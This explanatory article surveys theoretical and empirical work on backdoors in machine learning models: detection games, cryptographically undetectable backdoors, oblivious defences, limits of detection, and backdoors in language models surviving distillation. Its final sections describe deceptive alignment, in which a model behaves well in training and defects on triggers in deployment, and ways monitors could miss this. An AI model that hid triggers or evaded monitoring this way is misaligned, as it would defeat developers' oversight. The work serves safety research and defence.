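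Multiplying out gives $x_1x_2\cdots x_{n-1} \vee x_nx_{n-1}$, where the long product is again a separate part of the formula. That product equals 1 on only a $2^{-(n-1)}$ fraction of random inputs, so a defender who checked this version would catch the trigger immediately. Christiano and colleagues therefore suggest that a mechanistic defence for formulas might begin by rewriting the formula.

They don't say which rewriting to use, and multiplying out won't do in general. A formula such as

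$$(x_1 \vee x_2)(x_3 \vee x_4)\cdots(x_{99} \vee x_{100})$$

has 50 short brackets, and multiplying them out gives $2^{50}$ products, about $10^{15}$.

Rewriting can also create rare events in a formula with no backdoor. For example, one can write $x_3x_4$ as an OR of four products, one for each combination of $x_1$ and $x_2$. Every input on which the function is 1 then activates a product that only 1/16 of inputs activate, and using more irrelevant bits can make this share arbitrarily small. The rewriting therefore has to expose rare conditions that affect the output without creating ones that don't, and do so in polynomial time even when an attacker has designed the formula to make this hard.

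### Shallow circuits

In Question 7.1 of their paper, Christiano and colleagues ask whether any fast defence for formulas exists. They state the question for circuits of polynomial size and logarithmic depth, where depth now means the largest number of gates between an input and the output, but the two versions are equivalent. A circuit of depth $c\log_2 n$ with two-input gates unfolds into a formula with at most about $n^c$ gates, and a standard balancing procedure turns any formula back into a circuit of logarithmic depth. Both conversions are fast, so a defender for one kind of description can handle the other.

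The question is interesting because relearning is probably not an option for this class. Servedio traces hardness results of this kind to a paper by Kearns and Valiant, and the relevant one relies on the difficulty of computing cube roots modulo a large number $N$. If $N$ is the product of two suitable secret primes, anyone can compute the remainder $y$ when $x^3$ is divided by $N$, but nobody knows a fast way to recover $x$ from $y$ without the primes.

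Anyone who knows the primes can compute a number $d$ such that $y^d$ has remainder $x$ when divided by $N$. For example, if $N = 5 \times 11 = 55$, then $d = 27$. The cube of 8 is 512, which has remainder 17. Repeated squaring shows that $17^2$, $17^4$, $17^8$ and $17^{16}$ have remainders 14, 31, 26 and 16. Since $27 = 16 + 8 + 2 + 1$, the cube root is the remainder of $16 \times 26 \times 14 \times 17$, which is 8.

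Only the repeated squaring needs a deep circuit, so Kearns and Valiant put the squares in the input. The circuit then only has to multiply the entries that $d$ selects and take the remainder, which is possible in logarithmic depth. Anyone can produce labelled examples without knowing $d$, by choosing $x$, cubing it, squaring the result repeatedly, and using one bit of $x$ as the label. A fast learner for shallow circuits could learn each bit from such examples, which would give a fast way to take most cube roots.

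If cube roots are hard to compute, Corollary 5.2 cannot provide a defence, but other kinds of defence might still work. If one did, shallow circuits would be the natural example that Christiano and colleagues are looking for.

The attack on general circuits does not carry over either. The attacker must choose both functions from the class, so the *obfuscated* circuits would need logarithmic depth. Indistinguishability obfuscation comes with no guarantee about depth, and obfuscating even a very shallow circuit might produce a deep one. The pseudorandom function is less of a problem. The tree construction used in the general attack is too deep because it applies a generator $n$ times in a row, but some candidates based on factoring can be computed in logarithmic depth. An attacker would need one that also allows puncturing.

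The attacker may not need obfuscation here either. In a footnote, the Alignment Research Center suggests that a *private* puncturable pseudorandom function, whose punctured keys hide which input they leave out, might be enough for the general attack. If this is right, and someone built such a function that a circuit of logarithmic depth could evaluate, shallow circuits would also be undefendable.

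No one appears to have published an answer either way as of early December 2026. The Alignment Research Center says the open question about its game that it would most like others to work on is whether mechanistic defences exist. So far, the depth check is the only mechanistic defence with a proof for a natural class.

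## What changes when attacker and defender play by other rules?

The attacks and defences so far belong to one game, in which the defender holds the full model and one input, the trigger is drawn at random, and the attacker must stay inside a known class of functions. Other researchers have changed these rules, and some of their results seem at first to contradict the ones above. The table compares four variants. A statistical barrier stops even a defender with unlimited computing time, while a computational barrier stops only a defender whose computing time is limited.

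| Change of rule | What the defender has | What the defender must do | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| No suspicious input | The model | Say whether it contains a backdoor | Computational barrier, and a statistical one for some networks |
| A good label is enough | Answers from the model, one input, sometimes trusted examples | Give a label that the attacker cannot steer | Cheap defences for some structured functions |
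| No knowledge of the attacker | The model and clean examples | Say whether the training data contained a backdoor | Statistical barrier |
| Attacker acts only through labels | The model and labelled triggers | Reconstruct the trigger rule | No barrier that the attacker does not also face |

### The defender sees only the model

A bank that inspects a loan classifier before signing the contract must judge it without a suspicious application to examine. Goldwasser and colleagues formalised this situation in 2022. An honest training algorithm produces a classifier $h$, while a dishonest trainer produces a classifier $\tilde h$ and a secret *backdoor key*. Anyone with the key can flip the answer of $\tilde h$ on any input by changing the input slightly. The backdoor is undetectable if no polynomial-time test can distinguish $\tilde h$ from $h$.

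If one-way functions exist, a trainer can hide such a backdoor in any classifier from a test limited to submitting inputs and reading the outputs. The proof uses digital signatures, which only the holder of a secret key can produce but anyone can check. The backdoored classifier checks whether part of each input is a valid signature on the rest. If it is, the attacker decides the output. Ordinary inputs practically never contain a valid signature, and finding one without the key would mean forging it. Even someone who has seen many triggers can't make a new one without the key.

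This backdoor is hidden only from testers who don't read the code. An inspector who reads it can find the signature check but can't feasibly find an input that passes. Given a suspicious input, the inspector could run the check on it, so runtime detection is easy here.

Goldwasser and colleagues also hide backdoors from inspectors who read everything, including the weights and the training data, but only for particular training methods. Their main example is a network with one hidden layer, whose first set of weights is random and never changes during training. The trainer uses the prescribed data and algorithm and tampers only with these random weights. If certain lattice problems are hard, no fast test can distinguish the result from an honestly trained network. An inspector with unlimited time could distinguish them if there were enough random weights to examine, so the barrier is computational.

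This second kind of backdoor is easy to copy because the attacker adds the same secret vector to every input. Anyone who sees one input before and after the change can work out that vector. Goldwasser and colleagues leave open whether the backdoor would survive further training.

#### Backdoors that unlimited time does not reveal

A more recent result holds even when the inspector has unlimited time. In *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026) prove that a trainer can tamper with certain deep networks so that the full description of the network has almost the same probability distribution as an honest network's. If the first layer compresses $n$ numbers to $m$, no test can tell the two apart with an advantage of more than about $\sqrt{m/n}$, up to logarithmic factors. When a million numbers are compressed to 100, $\sqrt{m/n}$ is 1%.

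The theorem covers networks with a fixed random first layer, later layers that roughly preserve distances, and inputs made of whole numbers from a limited range. With the key, the trainer can turn any input into a different one that the network maps to almost the same output. Without the key, no fast algorithm can find a pair of inputs with outputs nearly as close, if standard lattice problems are hard. Detecting the tampering is statistically impossible, but exploiting it without the key is only computationally hard, because an exhaustive search would find such a pair.

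A backdoor can be invisible even to an inspector with unlimited time because honest networks of this kind contain such pairs too. The inspector can find the pairs but can't tell whether the trainer knew of one in advance. This doesn't conflict with the result for the detection game, where the attacker changes the function's value at the trigger and an unlimited defender can often infer the original value. Bogdanov and colleagues also suggest a harmless use, in which a trainer reveals a pair to prove who trained the network, and checking the proof takes two runs of the model.

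They also point out that Goldwasser and colleagues (2022) didn't prove that the key gives its holder an advantage over others looking for misclassified inputs. In the lattice-based construction, the key gives no such advantage, because a fast algorithm can do better than the key's owner without using the key.

#### What can the bank do instead?

A bank that cannot detect a backdoor may still be able to neutralise it. Goldwasser and colleagues consider several ways, including one in which the bank supplies the random numbers itself and demands a cryptographic proof that the supplier followed the agreed training procedure. This helps if the supplier only provides computing power, but a bank that is also paying for expertise may not have an agreed procedure to check.

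Further training is not a reliable defense either. Goldwasser and colleagues show how to turn any neural network into one of similar size that computes the same function but never changes under gradient descent, the standard training method.

They also analyse a runtime defence, *randomised smoothing*. The defender runs the model on several copies of the input, each with random noise added, and averages the answers. If the noise is much larger than the attacker's change to the input, the change has little effect on the average. The defence needs only a constant number of runs and keeps the model accurate if the true labels vary smoothly from one input to the next. But an attacker who knows the noise level can plan for larger changes, and too much noise makes the classifier useless.

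### The defender only has to give a good label

*Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) identifies another weakness of smoothing, which is that it only queries the model near the suspicious input. An attacker who has picked a target can corrupt the model's answers throughout that neighbourhood and hardly change its overall accuracy. The paper's defence queries inputs spread over the entire distribution, where a model with good accuracy must mostly be right.

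The method relies on *random self-reducibility*, an idea from the 1980s. A problem has this property if one can work out the answer to any particular question from the answers to random questions. Parity functions are a simple example. For any key, and any two ten-bit strings $x$ and $u$,

$$f(x) = f(u) \oplus f(x \oplus u),$$

where $\oplus$ adds bits without carrying, so that $1 \oplus 1 = 0$. Suppose someone has given us a program that should compute $f$ but is wrong on 1% of inputs, including the $x$ we care about. We pick $u$ at random, ask for the values at $u$ and $x \oplus u$, and combine them. Each of the two strings is uniformly random on its own, so the chance that either answer is wrong is at most 2%. If we repeat this five times and take the majority, the result is wrong less than once in 10,000 times.

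We never found out whether the program had a backdoor, or where, which is why the defence is called "oblivious". Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues compare it to handwashing, which removes germs without anyone having to see them.

#### How the rules differ

In this setting nature chooses the distribution and the true labels, and the attacker chooses the input $x^*$, which reverses their roles in the detection game. Here the attacker may also supply any function that is accurate on average, whether or not it belongs to the class. In the parity example, the faulty program doesn't compute a parity function, so the defender can't rely on the large distance between any two parities. The defender needs only black-box access to the model.

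The defender must output a *canonical* label. For each distribution of labelled data, the defender fixes in advance an ideal model, or a distribution over ideal models, that doesn't depend on what the attacker supplies. The defender's output must be almost the same as the ideal model's for any sufficiently accurate model the defender receives. The ideal model must be accurate on average but may be wrong at $x^*$, although the attacker cannot choose where it is wrong. A canonical label need not match the original function's label, so it doesn't show whether the input is a trigger.

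A defender with enough trusted labelled examples could ignore the supplied model and train a new one. A defence of this kind is therefore worthwhile only if it needs fewer examples or less computing time than training from scratch.

#### Linear functions and polynomials

Suppose the true labels are close to a linear function of $n$ real numbers, and inputs are drawn uniformly from a bounded convex region, such as a ball. The parity trick doesn't carry over directly, because $x^* - u$ may fall outside the region or into a part the attacker has corrupted.

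Instead, the defender draws a random point $x$ and then a second point $x'$ on the line through $x^*$ and $x$, choosing $x'$ so that it is also uniform over the region. Picking $x'$ uniformly along the line would not achieve this. If $x^*$ is the centre of a ten-dimensional ball, half of the points picked that way would lie within half the radius, which contains only 0.1% of the volume. The model is probably accurate at both $x$ and $x'$, so the defender extrapolates linearly from the model's outputs at these points to $x^*$. It repeats this with fresh points and takes the median of the results.

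The number of queries doesn't grow with $n$, and the defender needs no labelled examples, whereas learning a linear function from scratch takes a number of examples proportional to $n$. But to guarantee an answer within $\delta$ of the ideal one, the method needs a model accurate to within $\delta/(20n)$ on most inputs. With 100 variables, that error bound is 2,000 times smaller than the one guaranteed for the answer.

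Within that margin the attacker can still push the answer up or down. If the noise in the true labels is harmless and the defender has some trusted examples, a refined version compares the model with the examples, estimates any systematic shift, and subtracts it. The attacker can then make individual answers more variable but cannot bias them. The loss of precision also drops from a factor of about $n$ to about $n^{0.9}$.

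For polynomials of degree $k$, the defender uses $k+1$ points on a line and fits a polynomial through the answers. Precision now drops by a factor of about $(nk^2)^k$. For cubic polynomials in 100 variables, that is about 700 million, even if the hidden constant is 1.

Much of this loss is unavoidable if the defender must recover the true value. The polynomial $1 - (x_1^2 + \dots + x_n^2)$ on the unit ball equals 1 at the centre, but in 1,000 dimensions it is below 0.032 on all but about one in ten million points. A defender who receives a model that always outputs 0 can't tell whether the true function is 0 everywhere or this polynomial, and the two differ by 1 at the centre. The detection game avoids such cases by drawing the trigger at random, since a random point is almost never near the centre.

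#### Cleaning a whole model

Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues can also produce an entire clean model when the inputs are uniform and the true labels are close to a *Fourier-heavy* function. Such a function's correlation with each parity is either zero or at least some threshold $\tau$ in absolute value.

The defender runs the Goldreich–Levin search on the supplied model to find the parities that matter, then estimates their weights from trusted random examples. The supplied model contributes only the list of parities, and any accurate enough model yields the same list, so the attacker has practically no influence on the final model.

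Decision trees of depth $\log_2 n$ are Fourier-heavy with $\tau = 2/n$. The defence takes polynomial time for them, whereas learning them from random examples takes about $n^{\log n}$ steps with the standard method. The defence is faster because the defender can query the untrusted model for information that random examples would not provide.

The requirements are strict, however. For 0/1 labels, the supplied model must be wrong on at most a $(\tau/12)^2$ share of inputs, which is about one in 38 million at $n = 1024$. If the cleaned model is allowed eight times that error rate, the formula for the number of trusted examples gives a value in the trillions.

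No such method can beat relearning for every distribution. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues derive this from a 2009 theorem by Vitaly Feldman, which covers learning when no function in the class fits the labels perfectly. Suppose a learner did well on all distributions by asking questions. One could draw a large random sample, treat it as the entire distribution, and answer every question from the sample's labels. The same learner would then work without any questions, in about the same time. This argument doesn't apply to methods built for uniform inputs, because a finite sample is far from uniform over all $2^n$ strings. It also doesn't rule out faster defences that read the model's code.

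### The defender knows nothing about the attacker

Pichler, Romanelli and colleagues (2024) prove in *On the (In)feasibility of ML Backdoor Detection as an Hypothesis Testing Problem* that no detector can work against every backdoor unless the set of possible data points is very small. Much practical research looks for such a detector.

In their setting, clean training examples come from a distribution $P_0$. An attacker may replace a share of the $N$ training examples with draws from another distribution, $P_b$. The detector receives the trained model and some additional clean examples, and must say whether the attack took place. It must do so for every pair of distributions that overlap by at most a small amount $\beta$. (With no such condition, $P_b$ could be almost identical to $P_0$, and nobody could detect the difference.)

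If there are infinitely many possible data points, every detector has an error of 1/2, the same as guessing, against some pair. This holds even if the detector is given the training data and the exact $P_0$. The proof doesn't depend on computing time, so the barrier is statistical.

For finite sets, the obstacle resembles the birthday problem. Suppose there are a million possible data points and clean data are uniform over them. The attacker secretly picks 1,000 of the points at random and draws all the training data from those, so $\beta = 0.001$. With ten training examples, the chance that any point appears twice is about 4.5%. Otherwise the detector sees ten different random points, exactly as it would with clean data, so it must be wrong at least 47% of the time. Repeats become common enough to reveal the attack only after roughly $\sqrt{\beta N}$ examples, where $N$ is the number of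 possible points.

Pichler and colleagues calculate how many training examples an error of 10% would require with $\beta = 0.001$:

| Dataset | Minimum number of training examples |
|---|---|
| Iris (flower measurements) | $10$ |
| Heart Disease (patient records) | $10^5$ |
| Adult (census records) | $10^9$ |
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | $10^{942}$ |
| ImageNet (photographs) | $10^{181252}$ |

Detection also provably works when the set of possible data points is very small. With ten possible points and a tenth of the data replaced, about 26,500 training examples are enough for a detector that knows $P_0$ to get the error below 10%.

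#### Why this does not contradict the VC-dimension result

Pichler and colleagues extend their theorem to single inputs. The detector sees either a clean model with a clean input or a backdoored model with a backdoored input, much like heads and tails in the detection game. If the two cases are equally likely and there are infinitely many data points, the detector can again only guess. In the detection game, however, the unlimited defender almost always wins if $d\varepsilon$ is small.

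In Pichler and colleagues' setting, the defender cannot rely on a known function class or a limit $\varepsilon$ on how often the two models disagree. The attacker also chooses where the backdoored inputs come from, instead of having to use a random ordinary input as the trigger.

The two results agree if we remove the restriction on the class. Suppose that the attacker may use all 0/1 functions on ten-bit inputs. This class shatters all 1,024 inputs, so $d = 1024$. With uniform inputs and an attacker who may change a single output, $\varepsilon = 1/1024$, and the earlier upper limit on the defender's confidence is

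$$1 - \frac{(d-1)\varepsilon}{2} = 1 - \frac{1023}{2048} \approx 0.5005.$$

So the VC-dimension result also gives practically no protection when nothing is known about the functions.

Pichler and colleagues conclude that a detector must be "adversary-aware", meaning it must rely on assumptions about the attack or the data. The class $\mathcal{F}$ and the limit $\varepsilon$ are such assumptions. They don't require the defender to know the attacker's method, and the attacker may know the defender's method.

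The impossibility theorem means that for each detector there is some attack that defeats it, but existing detectors may still work against the attacks they were built for. Pichler and colleagues construct such an attack against a simple detector that projects the training data onto one direction and tests whether the resulting values have the expected distribution. Their attacker moves points and swaps their labels so that these values keep the same distribution. When about half of 150 examples were altered, the classifier's decision boundary changed but the test didn't detect anything unusual.

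They also criticise how researchers evaluate defences. Almost all the evaluations they looked at used only backdoored models and did not report how often a defence flags a clean one.

### The attacker can only label training data

Christiano and colleagues let the attacker write the function directly, so the attacker can use obfuscation to defeat every fast defender of general circuits. Many real attackers can only add examples to a training set. Kaneko proves that such an attacker can't install a trigger rule that is too hard for others to learn.

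The *trigger rule* $V$ outputs 1 on triggers and 0 on all other inputs. The attacker labels random inputs with $V$ and trains a model to misbehave exactly when the label is 1. If this works, the model misbehaves on new triggers and behaves normally on other new inputs, so anyone can predict $V$ on a new input by checking whether the model misbehaves on it. The training procedure is therefore a learning algorithm for $V$, because it turns labelled examples of $V$ into a program that predicts $V$.

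Therefore, if no fast algorithm can learn $V$, no fast training procedure can install it this way. If training can install it, a defender with as many labelled examples can run the same procedure and get an equally accurate copy of the rule. Neither conclusion needs a cryptographic assumption. The defender needs no more examples or computing time than the attacker, so there is no statistical or computational gap between them.

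Giving the attacker a secret key changes nothing. A defender with full access can read the key if it is part of the input or the system prompt. Otherwise, the key can affect the weights only through the labels.

#### A test on language models

Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters: Qwen2.5-7B, Llama-3-8B, Mistral-7B and Gemma-2-9B. Each input was a list of 16 whole numbers from 0 to 1,023. The trigger rule multiplied the numbers by secret weights, added the products, and fired if the remainder after dividing the sum by 1,024 was at least 512.

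In the easy version, one secret position had weight 1 and the rest had weight 0, so the rule only checked whether a single number was at least 512. In the hard version, all 16 weights were random. The attacker trained a model to print a fixed sentence when given a trigger. The defender trained the same base model to detect triggers, using the same number of examples as the attacker. The table gives the range of accuracies on new inputs across the four models. Chance accuracy is 0.5.

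| Number of triggers in training | Easy rule: attacker | Easy rule: defender | Hard rule: attacker | Hard rule: defender |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.49–0.52 | 0.48–0.54 | 0.49–0.51 | 0.49–0.51 |
| 100 | 0.53–0.62 | 0.51–0.59 | 0.48–0.51 | 0.49–0.51 |
| 1,000 | 0.68–0.83 | 0.67–0.79 | 0.49–0.52 | 0.50–0.52 |
| 10,000 | 0.86–0.94 | 0.85–0.93 | 0.50–0.51 | 0.48–0.51 |

Both sides improved together with the easy rule, but neither made progress with the hard one. The weights were equally secret in both versions, so secrecy alone didn't protect the rule. The hard rule defeats the kind of gradual training both sides used, though with only 16 numbers it isn't hard in the cryptographic sense.

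Three published attacks, with triggers based on sentence structure, writing style and word statistics, gave similar results. The attacker's average accuracy was 0.86, 0.79 and 0.90, and the defender's was 0.84, 0.80 and 0.88.

With the hard rule, the attacker's models still reached 0.82 to 0.87 on their training inputs, so they had memorised many individual triggers without learning the rule. That might be enough for an attacker who needs only a fixed list of triggers, and Kaneko's theorem doesn't rule it out. The poisoner that Hanneke and colleagues study doesn't need a general rule either, because it wants only one wrong answer on one known input.

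#### Where would the defender get the examples?

Kaneko assumes that the defender already has a representative set of labelled inputs, including triggers, and must reconstruct the whole rule. In the detection game, the defender only has to judge one unlabelled input. So Kaneko's theorem doesn't provide a strategy for the game, and it is consistent with the hardness of defending circuits.

It also doesn't cover attackers who tamper with the weights or with the random numbers used in training, as in the constructions of Goldwasser and colleagues, or attackers who design the poisoned inputs around a secret key.

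Getting the examples may be the hardest part in practice. In another experiment, the rule fired only if an input contained all of $k$ secret strings. With correct labels, the defender needed about as many examples as the attacker for every $k$ from 1 to 10. Kaneko then replaced the correct labels with ones obtained from the backdoored model with an existing method that searches for likely triggers. This made no difference for one or two strings. For three to eight, the defender typically needed about three times as many examples. With ten strings, most runs failed to reach 95% accuracy even with 10,000 examples.

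## What do the results say about deceptively aligned AI models?

Christiano and colleagues studied backdoors partly as an analogy for *deceptive alignment*, which can arise without an attacker. The term comes from a 2019 paper by Evan Hubinger and colleagues. It describes an AI system that behaves well in training because it has worked out that it is being trained, and badly once it sees signs that training is over. Mark Xu, who helped develop the detection game, described such a system on the podcast AXRP (2023) as one that keeps checking whether it would get away with murder. It always concludes in training that it wouldn't, then finds a situation in deployment where it would.

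Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center says in his talk on the paper that current training methods are good at improving average behaviour on the training inputs, but don't give good guarantees about the worst case. The analogy with the game goes as follows:

| In the game | In deceptive alignment |
|---|---|
| Distribution $\mathcal{D}$ | Training distribution |
| Original function $f$ | A model that cooperates everywhere |
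| Backdoored function $f^*$ | The deceptively aligned model |
| Trigger $x^*$ | An input on which that model misbehaves (a "defection trigger") |
| Attacker | The training process |

The last row is a worst-case assumption about what training might produce. The Alignment Research Center admits that this assumption creates a tension, because an unrestricted attacker always wins, while any particular restriction may be unrealistic for a training process. Runtime detection does fit the analogy well, since a developer can run a monitor alongside the model.

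### Is ε small enough?

An unlimited defender wins almost every game if ε is small compared with $1/d$, where $d$ is the VC dimension. The Alignment Research Center argues that ε is probably this small for deceptive models. A neural network's VC dimension is similar to its number of parameters, and the argument assumes that the number of training examples grows in proportion to the number of parameters. If ε were large compared with $1/d$, the model would misbehave often during training, and training would remove the behaviour. Any deception that survives training should therefore have a small ε, so defence should be statistically possible.

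However, ruling out a large ε doesn't quite show that ε is small enough. Suppose a network with $d$ parameters trains on $20d$ examples, and training corrects the model if it misbehaves even once. A model that misbehaves on a share ε of inputs avoids correction with probability about $e^{-20d\varepsilon}$. At $\varepsilon = 0.15/d$ this is 5%, so a model with a much larger ε is unlikely to avoid correction. But at that value the theorem only places the defender's best confidence between 50% and 92.5%. Guaranteeing 99% confidence requires an ε below $1/(1500d)$, and ruling out anything larger in the same way would take about 4,500 examples per parameter.

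The theorem may be too pessimistic about neural networks. The Alignment Research Center notes that VC bounds are notoriously weak for them, and that if networks learn better in practice than the bounds suggest, a defence that relies on learning will also work better.

### Triggers that never occur in training

A careful deceptive model might never misbehave in training, which would make ε exactly zero. This case shows the main flaw in the analogy, even though a zero ε sounds ideal for the defender.

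Suppose the first bit of the input is 0 in training and 1 in deployment. Let $f$ output the second bit, and let $f^*$ output 1 if exactly one of the first two bits is 1. The two functions agree on every training input and disagree on every deployment input. The theorem guarantees that the defender wins every game, but only because the trigger is drawn at random from the training distribution and so never starts with 1. In deployment, the defender can't tell which function it was given, because both fit the training examples equally well, and more computing time can't change that. The defender could use the given model to label some deployment inputs, but if that model is $f^*$, the labels will be the deceptive ones.

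Christiano and colleagues acknowledge that the game is a flawed model of deceptive alignment. The attacker in the game needs a strategy that works for a random trigger, whereas a deceptive model's triggers depend on its own reasoning, and its behaviour arises from the architecture and the training data. They suspect that the defence combining learning with voting works only because resampling avoids the randomly chosen trigger.

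Few published replies seem to address this point. Alek Westover, in reading notes titled *backdoors and deceptive alignment*, calls the random trigger "a little bit unfortunate" but accepts that the attacker can't be free to choose any trigger it likes.

### Would relearning remove the deception?

Even with a random trigger, relearning could fail because, in the analogy, ordinary learning produced the deceptive model. A defender who trains a new model may therefore get another deceptive one. Voting wouldn't help if all the voting models had the same fault.

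Other forms of regularisation (methods that favour more "normal" functions) have a similar problem. One of the Alignment Research Center's main worries about deceptive alignment is that many regularisers may favour it, because strategies based on pursuing goals are deeper and more general than the alternatives. Christiano and colleagues think the Boltzmann defence is more promising than voting, but they don't say it avoids this problem.

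The available experiments on language models use backdoors that researchers planted, so they can't show whether training would recreate deception that arose on its own. They do test whether a backdoor survives *distillation*, in which a "student" model learns to imitate a "teacher".

*Pay Attention to the Triggers* (De Muri, Vero and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to testing the game's defence. The researchers started with six backdoored versions of the language model Llama 2, each of which would answer harmful requests when the trigger was present. They distilled each one into a clean Llama 2 chat model with 7 billion parameters, using Alpaca, a popular set of ordinary instructions. Another language model then judged the answers to 300 harmful requests.

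| Trigger | Harmful answers with trigger: teacher | With trigger: student | Without trigger: student |
|---|---|---|---|
| One rare token | 23.3% | 0.7% | 3.0% |
| Any one of several tokens | 10.3% | 4.3% | 4.3% |
| Several tokens together | 36.7% | 3.7% | 4.3% |
| A phrase giving the current year | 21.0% | 5.7% | 3.7% |
| A particular topic | 19.3% | 5.0% | 2.0% |
| A code word at the end | 93.3% | 2.0% | 1.3% |

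The backdoors mostly disappeared because the triggers were rare or absent in the Alpaca instructions, so the students were trained on hardly any backdoored behaviour. Similarly, most samples in the voting defence contain none of the inputs that the attacker has changed.

These triggers were not random in the game's sense, because the attacker picked the token, phrase or topic. The students also started as clean models that already refused most harmful requests, and a developer worried about deception may not have such a model. The experiment did not include a vote or a decision about individual inputs. De Muri and colleagues showed that an attacker who anticipates the distillation data can design a backdoor that survives distillation.

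#### When the trigger gets into the sample

In *Inherited or Learned?*, Sumit, Rahman and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when the distillation prompts do contain the trigger. Their teacher models, from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families, gave a fixed refusal whenever a prompt contained a certain two-letter string. The students, smaller models from the same families, learned from 3,000 prompts. The researchers measured how much more often each model refused with the true trigger than with six other two-letter strings.

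When no prompt contained the trigger, this difference was within 0.004 of zero in every family. When 150 prompts (5%) ended with the trigger, the students refused on 95% to 97% of triggered inputs. In Llama and Gemma, most of this effect didn't depend on the teacher, since students that learned from human-written answers, with the refusal attached to the same 150 prompts, still refused on 87% to 93% of triggered inputs.

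In another version, Sumit and colleagues inserted the string at a random place in the prompt. The string itself stayed the same, so this isn't a random trigger in the game's sense either. The 5% condition is also far outside the range where the theorem helps. At $\varepsilon = 5\%$, the voting rule allows only four examples per vote.

#### When the sample looks clean

A backdoor can also pass from a teacher model to a student model through seemingly unrelated data. In *Beyond Owls*, Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) trained teachers to answer in French when a prompt contained a female name. They then trained students from the same base model, Qwen3.5-9B, on about 90,000 number sequences generated by the teachers. The sequences contained no names or French, but the students answered in French on 23.5% of prompts with female names and on none with male names. The teachers answered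 in French on 95.5% of prompts with female names.

This doesn't contradict the theorem. Dubiński and colleagues discarded every answer that the model without the backdoor would have given identically, and kept the half of the rest that was most characteristic of the teacher. In the game's terms, they selected inputs on which $f$ and $f^*$ disagree, so the whole sample was spoiled. The students also learned from the teacher's probabilities for each next token, which carry more information than a 0/1 label. (A student in a variant of the experiment learned from the chosen tokens alone and reached 17.0% at its best, but it had 4.5 million sequences.)

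Still, the result gives a developer reason to worry about relearning from the same starting point. Starting from a different base model may help. When Dubiński and colleagues tried to pass on a letter-counting skill in this way, it didn't transfer from Qwen to a model from another family. But *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026) reports that hidden transfer doesn't require the two models to share their initial weights, training data or architecture.

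#### Comparing two models on one input

*SpecGuard* (Wen, Salem and colleagues, 2026) compares two models' answers to the same input, as the voting defence does, but does so while a language model is running. Many services speed up a large model by having a small one draft the next few tokens, which the large model accepts or rejects. The paper's detector raises an alarm if the acceptance rate is unusual. With a clean drafter and 300 pairs of prompts, it scored between 0.929 and 0.974 on four kinds of backdoor, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. When the backdoor only steered conversations subtly towards a brand, the score fell to 0.572.

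Wen and colleagues also gave the drafter the same backdoor as the large model, which is roughly what would happen if relearning reproduced the fault. The two models then agreed more than usual on triggered inputs. A detector that looked only for low agreement scored between 0.08 and 0.13, far worse than guessing. Looking for unusually high agreement still worked, but the game's rule rejects an input only when the models disagree, so it would have missed these triggers.

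As of early December 2026, no published experiment appears to test the full defence, with distillation, voting and a trigger drawn at random after the original model is fixed.

### Models that are hard to read

The proof that no fast defender can protect general circuits relies on an obfuscated pseudorandom function with one altered value. Christiano and colleagues think ordinary training is unlikely to produce such a precise construction. They find it much more plausible that a trained network would be obfuscated in an informal sense, since people still struggle to understand how these networks work. The theorem doesn't cover networks that are merely confusing, so it suggests but doesn't prove that they would be hard to defend.

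Some evidence suggests that informal obfuscation can be overcome. Keenan and colleagues tested their method, which slightly varies a model's weights, on a language model obfuscated to fool detectors that read internal activations. Their method scored close to 1, better than those detectors.

Christiano and colleagues also hope for a mechanistic defence that would detect the process by which a model concludes that it is in training. They suggest that this process would be active on the trigger and inactive on most random inputs. In Xu's account, however, the model runs its check on every input, and only the result changes. A defence that looks for unusual activity would then have to detect a rare result from a check that always runs.

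#### What the training process could reveal

Developers have one advantage over the defender in the game, because they can watch the model being trained. In the attack on circuits, a defender who had the unpunctured key $K$ could recognise the trigger despite the obfuscation. Christiano and colleagues suggest that access to the training process, including the dataset, might likewise be enough to detect a deceptive model's triggers. Hilton recommends examining the training data and the model during training to see when the backdoor appears.

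The analogy between the key and a training record is also loose, because the key gives the right answer for every input and it isn't clear what in a training record would do the same. A developer could relearn the model from the dataset alone, but the earlier objection applies to that. Kaneko's theorem doesn't help, because it assumes labelled examples of triggers, and nobody labels a deceptive model's triggers. The record should probably also include the random numbers used in training, because Goldwasser and colleagues hid one of their backdoors in them.

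### Other versions of the game

The Alignment Research Center proposes four changes that might bring the game closer to deceptive alignment:

- The original function must come from learning on a dataset. If the attacker may also alter part of the dataset, this becomes the familiar data-poisoning problem.
- The attacker may choose the trigger, but only among inputs that satisfy some formal condition that is expensive to check.
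- The attacker has a limited computing budget.
- The defender sees a record of the attacker's computation, as a stand-in for watching the training process.

The last change would defeat the known attack on circuits, because the record would contain $K$. It is an open question whether another attack would succeed. Christiano and colleagues are most interested in variants like this one, in which the defender learns more about how the function was built.

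Westover's notes single out a combination of two of these ideas, in which the attacker has limited computing power but chooses the trigger freely. The limit alone wouldn't make defence possible, because an attacker who picks the trigger can still use the trick with single-point functions, which takes almost no computation.

Requiring the original function to be learned from a dataset would block that trick, at least with uniform inputs. If inputs have 100 bits, a million random examples will almost certainly not include the single input labelled 1. The usual learner for conjunctions would then return a function that is 0 everywhere, so the attacker would have no exception to remove.
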